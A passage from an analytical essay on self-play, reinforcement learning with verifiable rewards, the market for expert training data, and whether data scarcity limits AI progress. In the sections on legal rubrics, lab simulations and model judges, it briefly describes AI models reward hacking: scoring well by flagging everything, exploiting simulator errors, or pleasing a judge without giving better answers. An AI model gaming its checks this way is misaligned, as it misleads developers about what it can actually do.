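James Evans, who also worked on the study of simulated discussions, makes a broader argument with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi in a 2025 article in *Science*. They regard large models as cultural and social technologies, more like writing, printing or markets than like individual minds. These technologies help people use what others have learned. On this view, a model's abilities come from a large and varied society, and if that society stopped producing new ideas, the model would have less and less to pass on.

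A February 2026 article in The Conversation goes further and argues that human intelligence is collective, so comparing a model with one person is a mistake. It also says that about 80% of online content is in just ten languages, though people speak more than 7,000. The article gives no source for the 80%, but the figure is plausible given how much of the web is in English. When a language is missing from the web, facts and ways of life can be missing too. But the number of languages is a poor measure of the number of viewpoints, because billions of people with very different lives and beliefs speak the ten largest.

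When a machine can verify the answer to a task, people's varied judgments add nothing to the checking. A correct proof is correct no matter who wrote it or who checks it, so a program can check it without input from people of different cultures. Automated tests can check a computer program in the same way.

Diverse perspectives may still help with finding the answer. If every proof in the training data uses the same technique, a model may get stuck wherever that technique fails, like a team of solvers who all use the same step lengths. A mathematician from another tradition might supply the missing technique, and everyone could then see that it worked. One good example might be enough, so this supports including unusual work rather than collecting more opinions of the same kind.

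Many questions have a right answer that no machine can check yet, such as whether a new drug will be safe or a peace agreement will last. For these questions, the best argument for keeping people's thinking varied is that combining many judgments improves accuracy less when people make similar errors. People's errors will become more alike if more of them draft their forecasts and reports with the same few models. If the correlation between errors rose from 0.05 to 0.2, a crowd of any size would be at most as accurate as five independent people, instead of twenty. Developers would then have more text, but it would contain less information.

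For tasks with no right answer, such as writing a eulogy or planning a festival, the quality of an answer depends partly on people's varied tastes. A model needs to know what different people find moving or funny. Because that changes over time, even a model that could prove any theorem would need new human data for as long as people want its work to suit them.

Even if variety helps with finding answers, it may not have to come from people. A computer generated all the differences between Hong and Page's solvers by listing every possible set of steps, and it could immediately determine which of two solutions was better. An AI that can check its own attempts in the same way may be able to generate its own variety by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work.

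## Can a system get past human data by practising?

If a system can check whether its attempts succeeded, practice can replace human examples. The clearest case is the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and the one who controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without seeing any human games.

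### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters start out random, so it plays its first games almost at random. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue, spending more of them on moves that look promising. This search usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner get closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

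After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so the second match comes close to a test of whether human data helps, although Master also used some hand-written features. The team separately trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation alone therefore produced a much weaker player, but this doesn't prove that starting with human games does any harm.

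AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and came to prefer some variations that professionals had not known. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The program still needed a great deal of data, but it produced that data by playing 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing one game a day would take more than 13,000 years to play that many.

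Three conditions made this possible. First, the rules were exact, so the program could always determine which moves were legal and what position would follow. Second, simulating moves took very little compute. The program relied heavily on simulation, and the larger version was rated 5,185 with search but only 3,055 using its network alone, slightly below the earliest AlphaGo. Third, every game had a clear winner. To ensure this, the team trained with stricter scoring rules, because human rules are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled who controls which areas.

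Another advantage of Go is that two players who move at random still produce a winner, so the program had a result to learn from in its first game.

### From Go to language models

A program that types at random will practically never solve an algebra problem. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned from human text, and put a verifier in the place of the game's winner. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way:

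1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The model also earns a reward for laying out its answer as instructed.
3. The training algorithm scores each attempt against the other 15.
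4. It adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The score in the third step is:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward. Ignoring layout, if four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

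Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason during this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

People still wrote the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that dependence by having one model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the code to check the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so it is highest for puzzles that the model solves only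 rarely.

The best version with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of the same size, which had practised on 57,000 human-made questions, scored 48.6. But the lead came from programming. On mathematics alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while the best model that had practised on human mathematics questions scored 45.8.

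"Zero" refers to the practice stage in both cases, as the table shows.

| System | What it produced | What people had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Up to 29 million games | The rules, a scoring method, and the layout and symmetries of the board |
| R1-Zero | About 5.3 million answers | Most of a pre-training dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens, and most of at least 80,000 questions with answers or tests |
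| Absolute Zero | Puzzles and solutions | The text behind the Qwen and Llama models it started from, three types of puzzle, and one trivial example program |

Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from what those models had learned.

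### The odds of finding a solution

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 63% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.01% | About 693,000 |

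In the first case, a model will soon find a correct solution, and training on it makes the next one easier to find. In the second case, it will almost certainly not find one, and more practice of the same kind will hardly help.

Human examples can move a problem from the second row to the first. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. It will then complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If worked examples raise the success rate for each step to 63%, it will do so about once in a hundred. Dwarkesh Patel uses this to explain why developers need so many examples from experts. He describes reinforcement learning as using computation to find good data, which works only if the model already has some chance of producing it.

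*Absolute Zero* partly supports him, because the models that started out weaker generally improved less. Its method raised a Llama model's average score by only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2. The gains for Qwen models trained on code grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

But the formula doesn't imply Patel's further claim that models need huge numbers of expert examples in every field and skill. A model can also get within reach of a hard problem by solving easier ones first, or by practising something related. Practising only programming puzzles raised the mathematics score of Zhao and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model by 15.2 points. It is uncertain how far this transfer extends, since mathematics and programming have a lot in common.

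### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

If practice can only reinforce solutions that a model already finds occasionally, human text may still limit what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. They compared pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

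The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would be expected to solve 96% of the problems on average, and the trained model only 50%.

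Lucky guesses could have helped the original models, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind some of the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest questions that the original model solved in one test, 24 had at least one solution with valid working. The original models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the original models could have produced those answers themselves. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make models more efficient at reasoning they could already do, but leave open whether much longer training would change this.

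Other researchers soon reported exceptions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, and another study in which models had to combine simpler skills. Both reported behavior that the original models did not produce even when sampled many times. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row. The model learned to solve some of them during training but increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

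Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of succeeding in the next 256 without any further training. A second experiment in the same paper is therefore more convincing. Training the model only on questions it had failed in all eight attempts raised its overall pass@256 on difficult tests above the original model's.

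*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from getting the same problems right more often. Yang also counted the problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts and subtracted those that only the original solved, which should cancel most of the luck, and very little of the gain was left. In a sample of apparently new reasoning steps that a person had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared in the original model's attempts.

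Some of the gain may be even more superficial. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short training run raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to appear between the required tags, but accuracy changed much less when the marking ignored the tags. Training had amplified certain internal patterns, many of which concerned layout, and artificially strengthening them in the original model gave about the same improvement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that training changes which answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

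Two other recent papers help explain why the results conflict. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training is safest where correct answers are already common, and that a model easily loses the ability to solve problems it solves only occasionally. With a 1% success rate, 16 attempts will contain no correct answer 85% of the time, so training usually has no success to reinforce. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gain in heavily trained subjects, but the gain is visible in other subjects, where the model forgets less.

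Training can give a system a new ability even if the untrained system could have produced the same output by chance. AlphaGo Zero's random network gave every legal move some probability, so every game it later played was already possible before training, but training clearly did more than make random play more reliable. Yue and colleagues can reasonably reply that their original models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a developer to run. Their result is therefore a real criticism of the training runs they studied, but it's weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because a long run can reinforce a rare success until it becomes common and then build on it.

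More reliable steps can also make longer tasks possible. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do a task it almost never completed before. I think this explains much of the disagreement. The public evidence suggests that short training runs mostly improve reliability, and that longer or better-targeted ones can extend a model's abilities somewhat. None of the models that Yue and colleagues or Yang tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the largest systems.

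### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest case for practice in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future systems to learn from months or years of continuous activity rather than from short, separate conversations. These systems would act directly in the world and get their rewards from measured results, so a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They could also develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

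Silver and Sutton contrast these rewards with a person's opinion of an answer that nobody has tried. An expert who reads a cake recipe can reward only what looks good to them, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Rewards based on taste may still come from people, but with them the system can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. A proof checker uses exact rules to determine whether a proof is valid and takes little compute, so formal mathematics meets the same conditions as Go. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that practice can multiply the value of a human dataset, but people had already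 solved the Olympiad problems.

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, did go beyond the human record. It used a method developed from AlphaGo Zero's to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and it didn't learn from human algorithms. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the best known method took 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found one that took 47. Anyone can verify the result by checking that the formulas give the right product.

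Genewein and colleagues (2026) also cite a proof about fluid flow as an example of new knowledge, but it needs a different kind of verification. A long proof written in ordinary mathematical language can look convincing and still have a gap, so such a proof is unconfirmed until independent specialists have worked through it or a proof checker has accepted a formal version. Even then, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says and that nobody had proved it before. The matrix result is easy to check for correctness, so it is better evidence that a system can go beyond human data by practising.

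Neither example shows that a system could do the same in medicine or business. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models may have gained so little from practice because they usually answer a question once, without acting in an environment and seeing what happens. Silver and Sutton's proposal would address this, but it requires environments that are realistic enough for a system to learn from and practical to use millions of times.

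### Where nothing can cheaply check the answer

In laboratory science, experiments can test a system's answers, but they are slow and expensive. R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million attempts, which would take more than 14 years in a laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day. Simulations are faster, but a system that practises in one can learn to exploit its errors. For example, it might design drug compounds that bind perfectly in the simulation but do nothing in a cell.

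Silver and Hassabis wrote that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might help to solve the problem of protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids takes its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made great progress on this problem, but it learned largely from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Practice can't provide the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but it may still reduce the number of experiments needed, because a model that has become good at statistics and programming can choose better ones.

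Law has written rules, but they are less exact than the rules of Go. Two competent judges can read the same contract differently, and a case may take years to finish. A program can check whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation is accurate and whether a filing meets the deadline, so a model could practice those parts of the work. Checking whether an argument is persuasive is much harder. A developer could reward a model for predicting past judgments, but those judgments are human data, and the model would also learn to match the courts' mistakes.

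Developers often use another model as the judge when no exact verifier exists. Guo and colleagues did this to assess helpfulness when they developed R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. They used rewards from this judge in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked teaching the model to score well without giving better answers. For tasks with no reliable reward, they relied on examples created with human annotators and kept reinforcement learning short. They also left proofs out of the mathematics questions because it was difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

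R1's additional training seems to have helped much more with everyday requests than with maths. On the AIME, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The additional training combined human examples with text and judgments from models, so the improvement can't be attributed to human data alone. But practice on questions with exact answers had clearly not been enough to make R1-Zero good at everyday requests.

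Ethics is harder still, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Suppose a model advises a hospital on whether to tell a patient's relatives about an inherited disease against the patient's wishes. The hospital could record how many relatives sought treatment and how many patients stopped trusting their doctors. Those results would help the model predict the consequences of each choice, but not decide how much privacy is worth compared with an early diagnosis. If a developer wrote a formula for that trade-off, practising against it millions of times could make the model extremely good at applying the developer's opinion.

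## What do laboratories still buy from people, and does it drive progress?

AI laboratories pay experts to decide what a good answer looks like when no program can check it. Some experts write worked solutions, such as a securities filing with an explanation of each step. Others write rubrics, scoring guides that list what an answer should contain. Laboratories also buy practice environments, where a model attempts tasks in copies of the software people use at work. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and Bloomberg's financial data terminal.

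Not all of this data takes expertise to produce. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1, an American data company, pays hundreds of people to record how they handle objects at home to help train robots. Laboratories also license private archives, and Anthropic buys and scans books. DePue suggests that laboratories could also buy whole companies for their records.

### How a legal exercise becomes training data

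Patel mentions job listings for lawyers who can write realistic exercises in due diligence, the investigation of a company before someone buys it. Suppose a lawyer writes one about an imaginary software firm with 60 contracts. One contract lets the firm's biggest customer cancel if the firm is sold, and a later amendment limits that right. In the prompt, the lawyer asks for a memo on anything that could reduce the firm's value. The rubric awards points for finding the cancellation clause, spotting the amendment and estimating the revenue at risk.

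The vendor then has to make sure the task is possible and hard to cheat on. A second lawyer may attempt it without seeing the answer. If a model could score well by flagging every clause in all 60 contracts as a risk, the rubric has to deduct points for false alarms. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, as the most important sign of quality.

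In training, the model writes many memos, another model scores them against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write memos like those that scored well. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once about 70% of attempts succeed, the laboratory may drop the task for harder ones. The laboratory can also add the best memos to its mid-training text, or keep the task out of training and use it as a test.

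Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Mercor, a leading vendor, paid its experts an average of $95 an hour in 2025, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. At that rate, $2,000 buys about 14 hours of work if contractors receive about two-thirds of the price. Mechanize estimates that the computation for training on one task costs about another $2,400, but it builds environments and so benefits if laboratories decide that cheap tasks waste computation.

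According to the same interviews, experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise. One worry is that contractors use a language model to do the writing, which would leave the laboratory paying the rate for human work and receiving synthetic data.

### The size of the market

DePue puts spending with outside vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, and repeats a rumor that Mercor has $2 billion in revenue. The rumor is roughly right. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed an annualized $2 billion in July 2026. But an annualized figure projects recent sales over a full year, and Mercor was growing fast, so the company had actually taken in much less. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies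 on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

These are also gross figures. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, so Mercor keeps perhaps $600 to $800 million of each $2 billion. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that gross revenue had reached an annualized $3 billion by the end of October.

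Other vendors' revenue makes DePue's $7 billion total plausible. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, according to another article in The Information. Micro1 has reached $500 million, and an older figure for Surge AI is over $1 billion. With Mercor, these add up to $4.5 to $5.5 billion, not counting Scale AI, Turing and many smaller companies. The figures come from different dates, so they support DePue's total only as a rough estimate. The Business Research Company's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Annotation Industry Report 2026* (2026) puts the whole market at $2.51 billion for 2026. That is less than Sacra's estimate for Mercor alone, so the report presumably uses a much narrower definition.

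DePue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 has much weaker support. Spending would have to grow about 14-fold, or nearly double every year. Vendors have recently grown faster than that, but at least one major buyer plans to increase its spending more slowly. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Reaching $100 billion would take about a dozen buyers spending $8 billion each. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a conflicting forecast, in which OpenAI spends $500 million on training data and expects the cost to fall. The two forecasts may cover different kinds of data, and both are secondhand.

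DePue argues that data matters as much as computation, so laboratories should come to spend similar amounts on each. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computation for research in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic's finances ahead of their IPOs*. OpenAI's reported data budget for 2030 is about 7% of that amount.

Many of the people who promote this market have a stake in it. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it" while announcing $750 million in new funding for Mercor at a $20 billion valuation. He had also personally invested in Deeptune, an environment maker that Mercor later bought (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). DePue's essay is partly an investment case for data companies, which he presents as a good bet on advanced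 AI.

### Rich records or easy checking?

The main argument that data matters is that models are strongest where people have left detailed records. Von Werra says GitHub has 28 million public repositories and gains more than a billion commits (saved changes to code) a year. Programmers also discuss proposed changes there, so a model can learn from their mistakes and corrections as well as the finished program. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen team assembled up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. DePue says OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity come largely from focused data collection. He thinks models would do as well in accounting, law and many medical tasks if the data were as complete.

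AI models may have improved most in software and mathematics because answers there are easy to verify, rather than because the web has richer records of those subjects. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and that the gains were largest where answers could be verified. If o1 inherited GPT-4o's pre-training, richer web records can't explain why it improved so much more in some subjects than in others at that stage. Reinforcement learning still needed data, in the form of problems and answer keys.

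The new purchases won't show which explanation is right, because a due-diligence exercise with a rubric both records work that lawyers normally keep private and makes that work possible to grade. If models improve at due diligence after training on thousands of such exercises, either the record of the work or the ability to grade it could explain the improvement.

Training on one kind of task can improve performance on others, so Von Werra goes too far when he says there are "no notable signs of generalization". Training on code improved reasoning in ordinary language, and practice on programming puzzles improved scores in mathematics. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's o3 can work out where a photograph was taken, although nobody explicitly trained it to do so. But skills don't always transfer. One maker of environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't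 help much with other abilities, which gives laboratories a reason to buy tasks in each field separately.

### What fast catch-up proves

Patel starts from an Epoch AI finding that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed models by only four months. Rivals can't see a closed model's design or training settings, but they can collect its answers and train on them. Patel reasons that if secret algorithms drove progress, rivals would take longer to catch up, so data must be the main driver.

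Von Werra gives examples of this. Soon after ChatGPT's release, developers collected its conversations and trained other models on them. DeepSeek trained much smaller models on R1's written reasoning to teach them its way of reasoning.

Rivals' fast catch-up through distillation is weak evidence of what made the first model good, because distillation passes on abilities no matter where they came from. If a laboratory invented a much better algorithm and trained an excellent model on the same data as everyone else, rivals could still copy much of its ability by training on its answers. Fast catch-up is good evidence that a model's answers are useful training data.

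Rivals can also catch up by reading published methods, such as DeepSeek's detailed description of R1's training. Some also buy data from the same vendors. Micro1 can sell some of its datasets to several customers, at a gross margin of 80 to 90%. Inc. Russia reports complaints that other vendors are helping Chinese developers catch up by selling to them. Micro1's founder, whose company says it doesn't sell to those developers, cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 as evidence. He was criticizing competitors, but if he is right, some of the catch-up comes from shared human data rather than distillation.

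Easy distillation is also a reason to doubt DePue's prediction that private data will protect a company from competition. If competitors can use a model's answers to copy what it learned from an expensive dataset, the protection may last only a few months. Von Werra responds that a laboratory can keep its best models in-house and use them to train the ones it sells. Customers can still copy whatever the released models have learned.

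### Better data, better algorithms or more computation?

A more direct approach is to measure how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same ability. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the required computation halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Growth in computation contributed even more to progress over the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives annual gains of four- to eightfold, depending on the family of models and the method. Epoch AI discloses that Besiroglu now co-leads Mechanize.

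These estimates don't separate better data from better algorithms. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that its own figures don't either, because developers often don't disclose how they trained their models. In Epoch AI's later essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that the annual efficiency gain is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models' designs aren't very different.

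In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to developers now training on much better data. He thinks few recent changes to algorithms have had a large effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training, which both depend on good datasets.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a different explanation: a few changes in method save more computation as models get larger. Compared with the older LSTM design, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. At the scale of 2023 models, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest comes from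 adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and text, which itself means using more text. But the experiments didn't measure the effect of better data, and they stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figures for large models are extrapolated.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's website, comes closest to a direct test. It combined seven training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years. It scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

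| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Does it separate data from algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | No |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold, including post-training | No |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold at 10^23 operations | It measures algorithms only |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6-fold | Yes: 1.5-fold from data, 1.2-fold from recipes |

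The 12-fold gain from better data and the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes must overlap, because multiplying them gives 44-fold, while the measured gain from using both is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the data is counted first, it contributes a factor of 12 and the recipes add only a factor of 1.25. If the recipes are counted first, the data adds a factor of about four. Data's share, calculated in the same way as the transformer's 72%, is therefore between about half and nine-tenths. This share is still large, but less precise than the headline result suggests.

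Most of the datasets in this experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, so "better data" here hardly means more human data. The 2019 dataset did worse because its pages were less useful than those that later filters selected. It had enough text, with about 9 billion tokens, while a training run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter.

Greater variety didn't produce better results either. The Pile, which combined 22 sources including research papers, code, patents and parliamentary debates, did worse than the 2019 dataset of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The tests mostly used ordinary English, so they probably measured little of the benefit of the Pile's breadth. They would also have missed much of the value of a dataset about contract law.

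The result may not hold for the largest models. GPT-4's training took millions of times as much computation as the biggest runs in this experiment. A large model can learn from a wider range of pages than a small one, which has little capacity to spare for poor text. Many improvements to training recipes also keep very large runs from failing, which doesn't help small runs.

### What the spending shows

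None of these studies measures the effect of the expert tasks that laboratories now buy. Laboratories' willingness to pay shows that the tasks are useful, but not that they are necessary. A laboratory would pay $2,000 for a task that saved it $3,000 of computation, even if it could manage without it. Price is also a poor measure of how much data contributes to a model's capability. Models learned most of their information about the world from the public web, and developers got nearly all of that data free.

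Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while Barber and Denain estimate OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at around $19 billion in 2026. The two kinds of spending are complementary, because extra computation for reinforcement learning is of little use without good tasks to train on.

Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in four months, mostly from the companies with the most computation and the best synthetic data. These companies evidently haven't found a cheap substitute for experts, although some of the growth may come from moving work between vendors. A laboratory that stopped buying human data and fell behind would be much better evidence that the data was necessary. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, but it had also invested in Scale AI, a rival vendor, so it still had a source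 of human data, and its case is less informative than the growth in sales.

DePue expects the value of each new dataset to rise as models improve. If a model can do 99% of a job, data on the last 1% could let a company automate the whole job, which may be worth far more than another small improvement elsewhere. This makes sense for work where one failure ruins everything, such as operating a machine with nobody nearby. In an office, a person can often do the remaining 1%, so the last dataset is less valuable.

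### More occupations, or only more specialists?

Laboratories are buying data on a wider range of subjects. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics and code, but Barber and Denain found significant growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States and says each includes work that nobody has yet tested models on.

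Within each field, buyers want more specialized people. ForkLog reports that student-level knowledge used to be enough but that laboratories now recruit professionals from organizations such as NASA. *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs* (Ananthu C U, 2026) describes a similar shift in India, from routine labeling to model evaluation and red teaming, which means trying to make a model fail. Basu's company sells such work, so her account isn't neutral, but it fits the rest of the market. Micro1's home recordings are an exception, since almost anyone can record themselves washing dishes.

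Foody counts more than five million experts, but a much smaller group probably supplies most of the data. Mercor was paying contractors a little over $4 million a day in July, or about 80 cents per expert. At $95 an hour, that money would pay for around 42,000 hours of work, or about 5,300 people working full time, so most of the five million must do little or no paid work on a typical day.

Mercor expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as more ordinary companies pay for their own tests and training, according to the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026). For example, an insurer might buy exercises based on its own claims rules to adapt an open model. That would enlarge the market, but the exercises might never reach the developers of general models.

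Foody gives no breakdown by country or language, so it is hard to tell how much purchases are broadening across either. A vendor that hired Brazilian lawyers to write due-diligence exercises would add coverage of Brazilian law, but to add different viewpoints on the same problem, it would need several lawyers to write competing rubrics for the same 60 contracts. Vendors have a reason to avoid that, because a task is easier to sell when the experts agree on the answer.

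## Has data scarcity slowed AI, and what do forecasts assume?

Laboratories' spending on experts suggests that some kinds of data are scarce, but a shortage that money can fix doesn't necessarily slow AI. Prominent people in the field have publicly discussed a data limit since at least 2023, and enough time has passed to compare some of their statements with what happened.

### What people predicted

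In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, what the most likely explanation would be if AI stopped improving before it reached human level. Amodei named running out of data as one practical possibility and said that, on a naive view, this wasn't far off. But he guessed that data "will not be a blocker", because there are many sources of it and many ways to generate more. He declined to go into details, so outsiders couldn't check his reasons. He gave no number in that exchange, although people often credit him with a 10% estimate for a stall caused by lack of data.

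A year later, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024). The computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI examined four possible limits on that growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, data was the most uncertain of the four. On current trends, text would run short in about five years, but images, video and audio could triple the supply.

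A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Tripling Epoch's central estimate for human text gives 900 trillion. That would be just enough if a token of video improves a model about as much as a token of text. Otherwise, developers would need synthetic data or a larger model than the rule implies.

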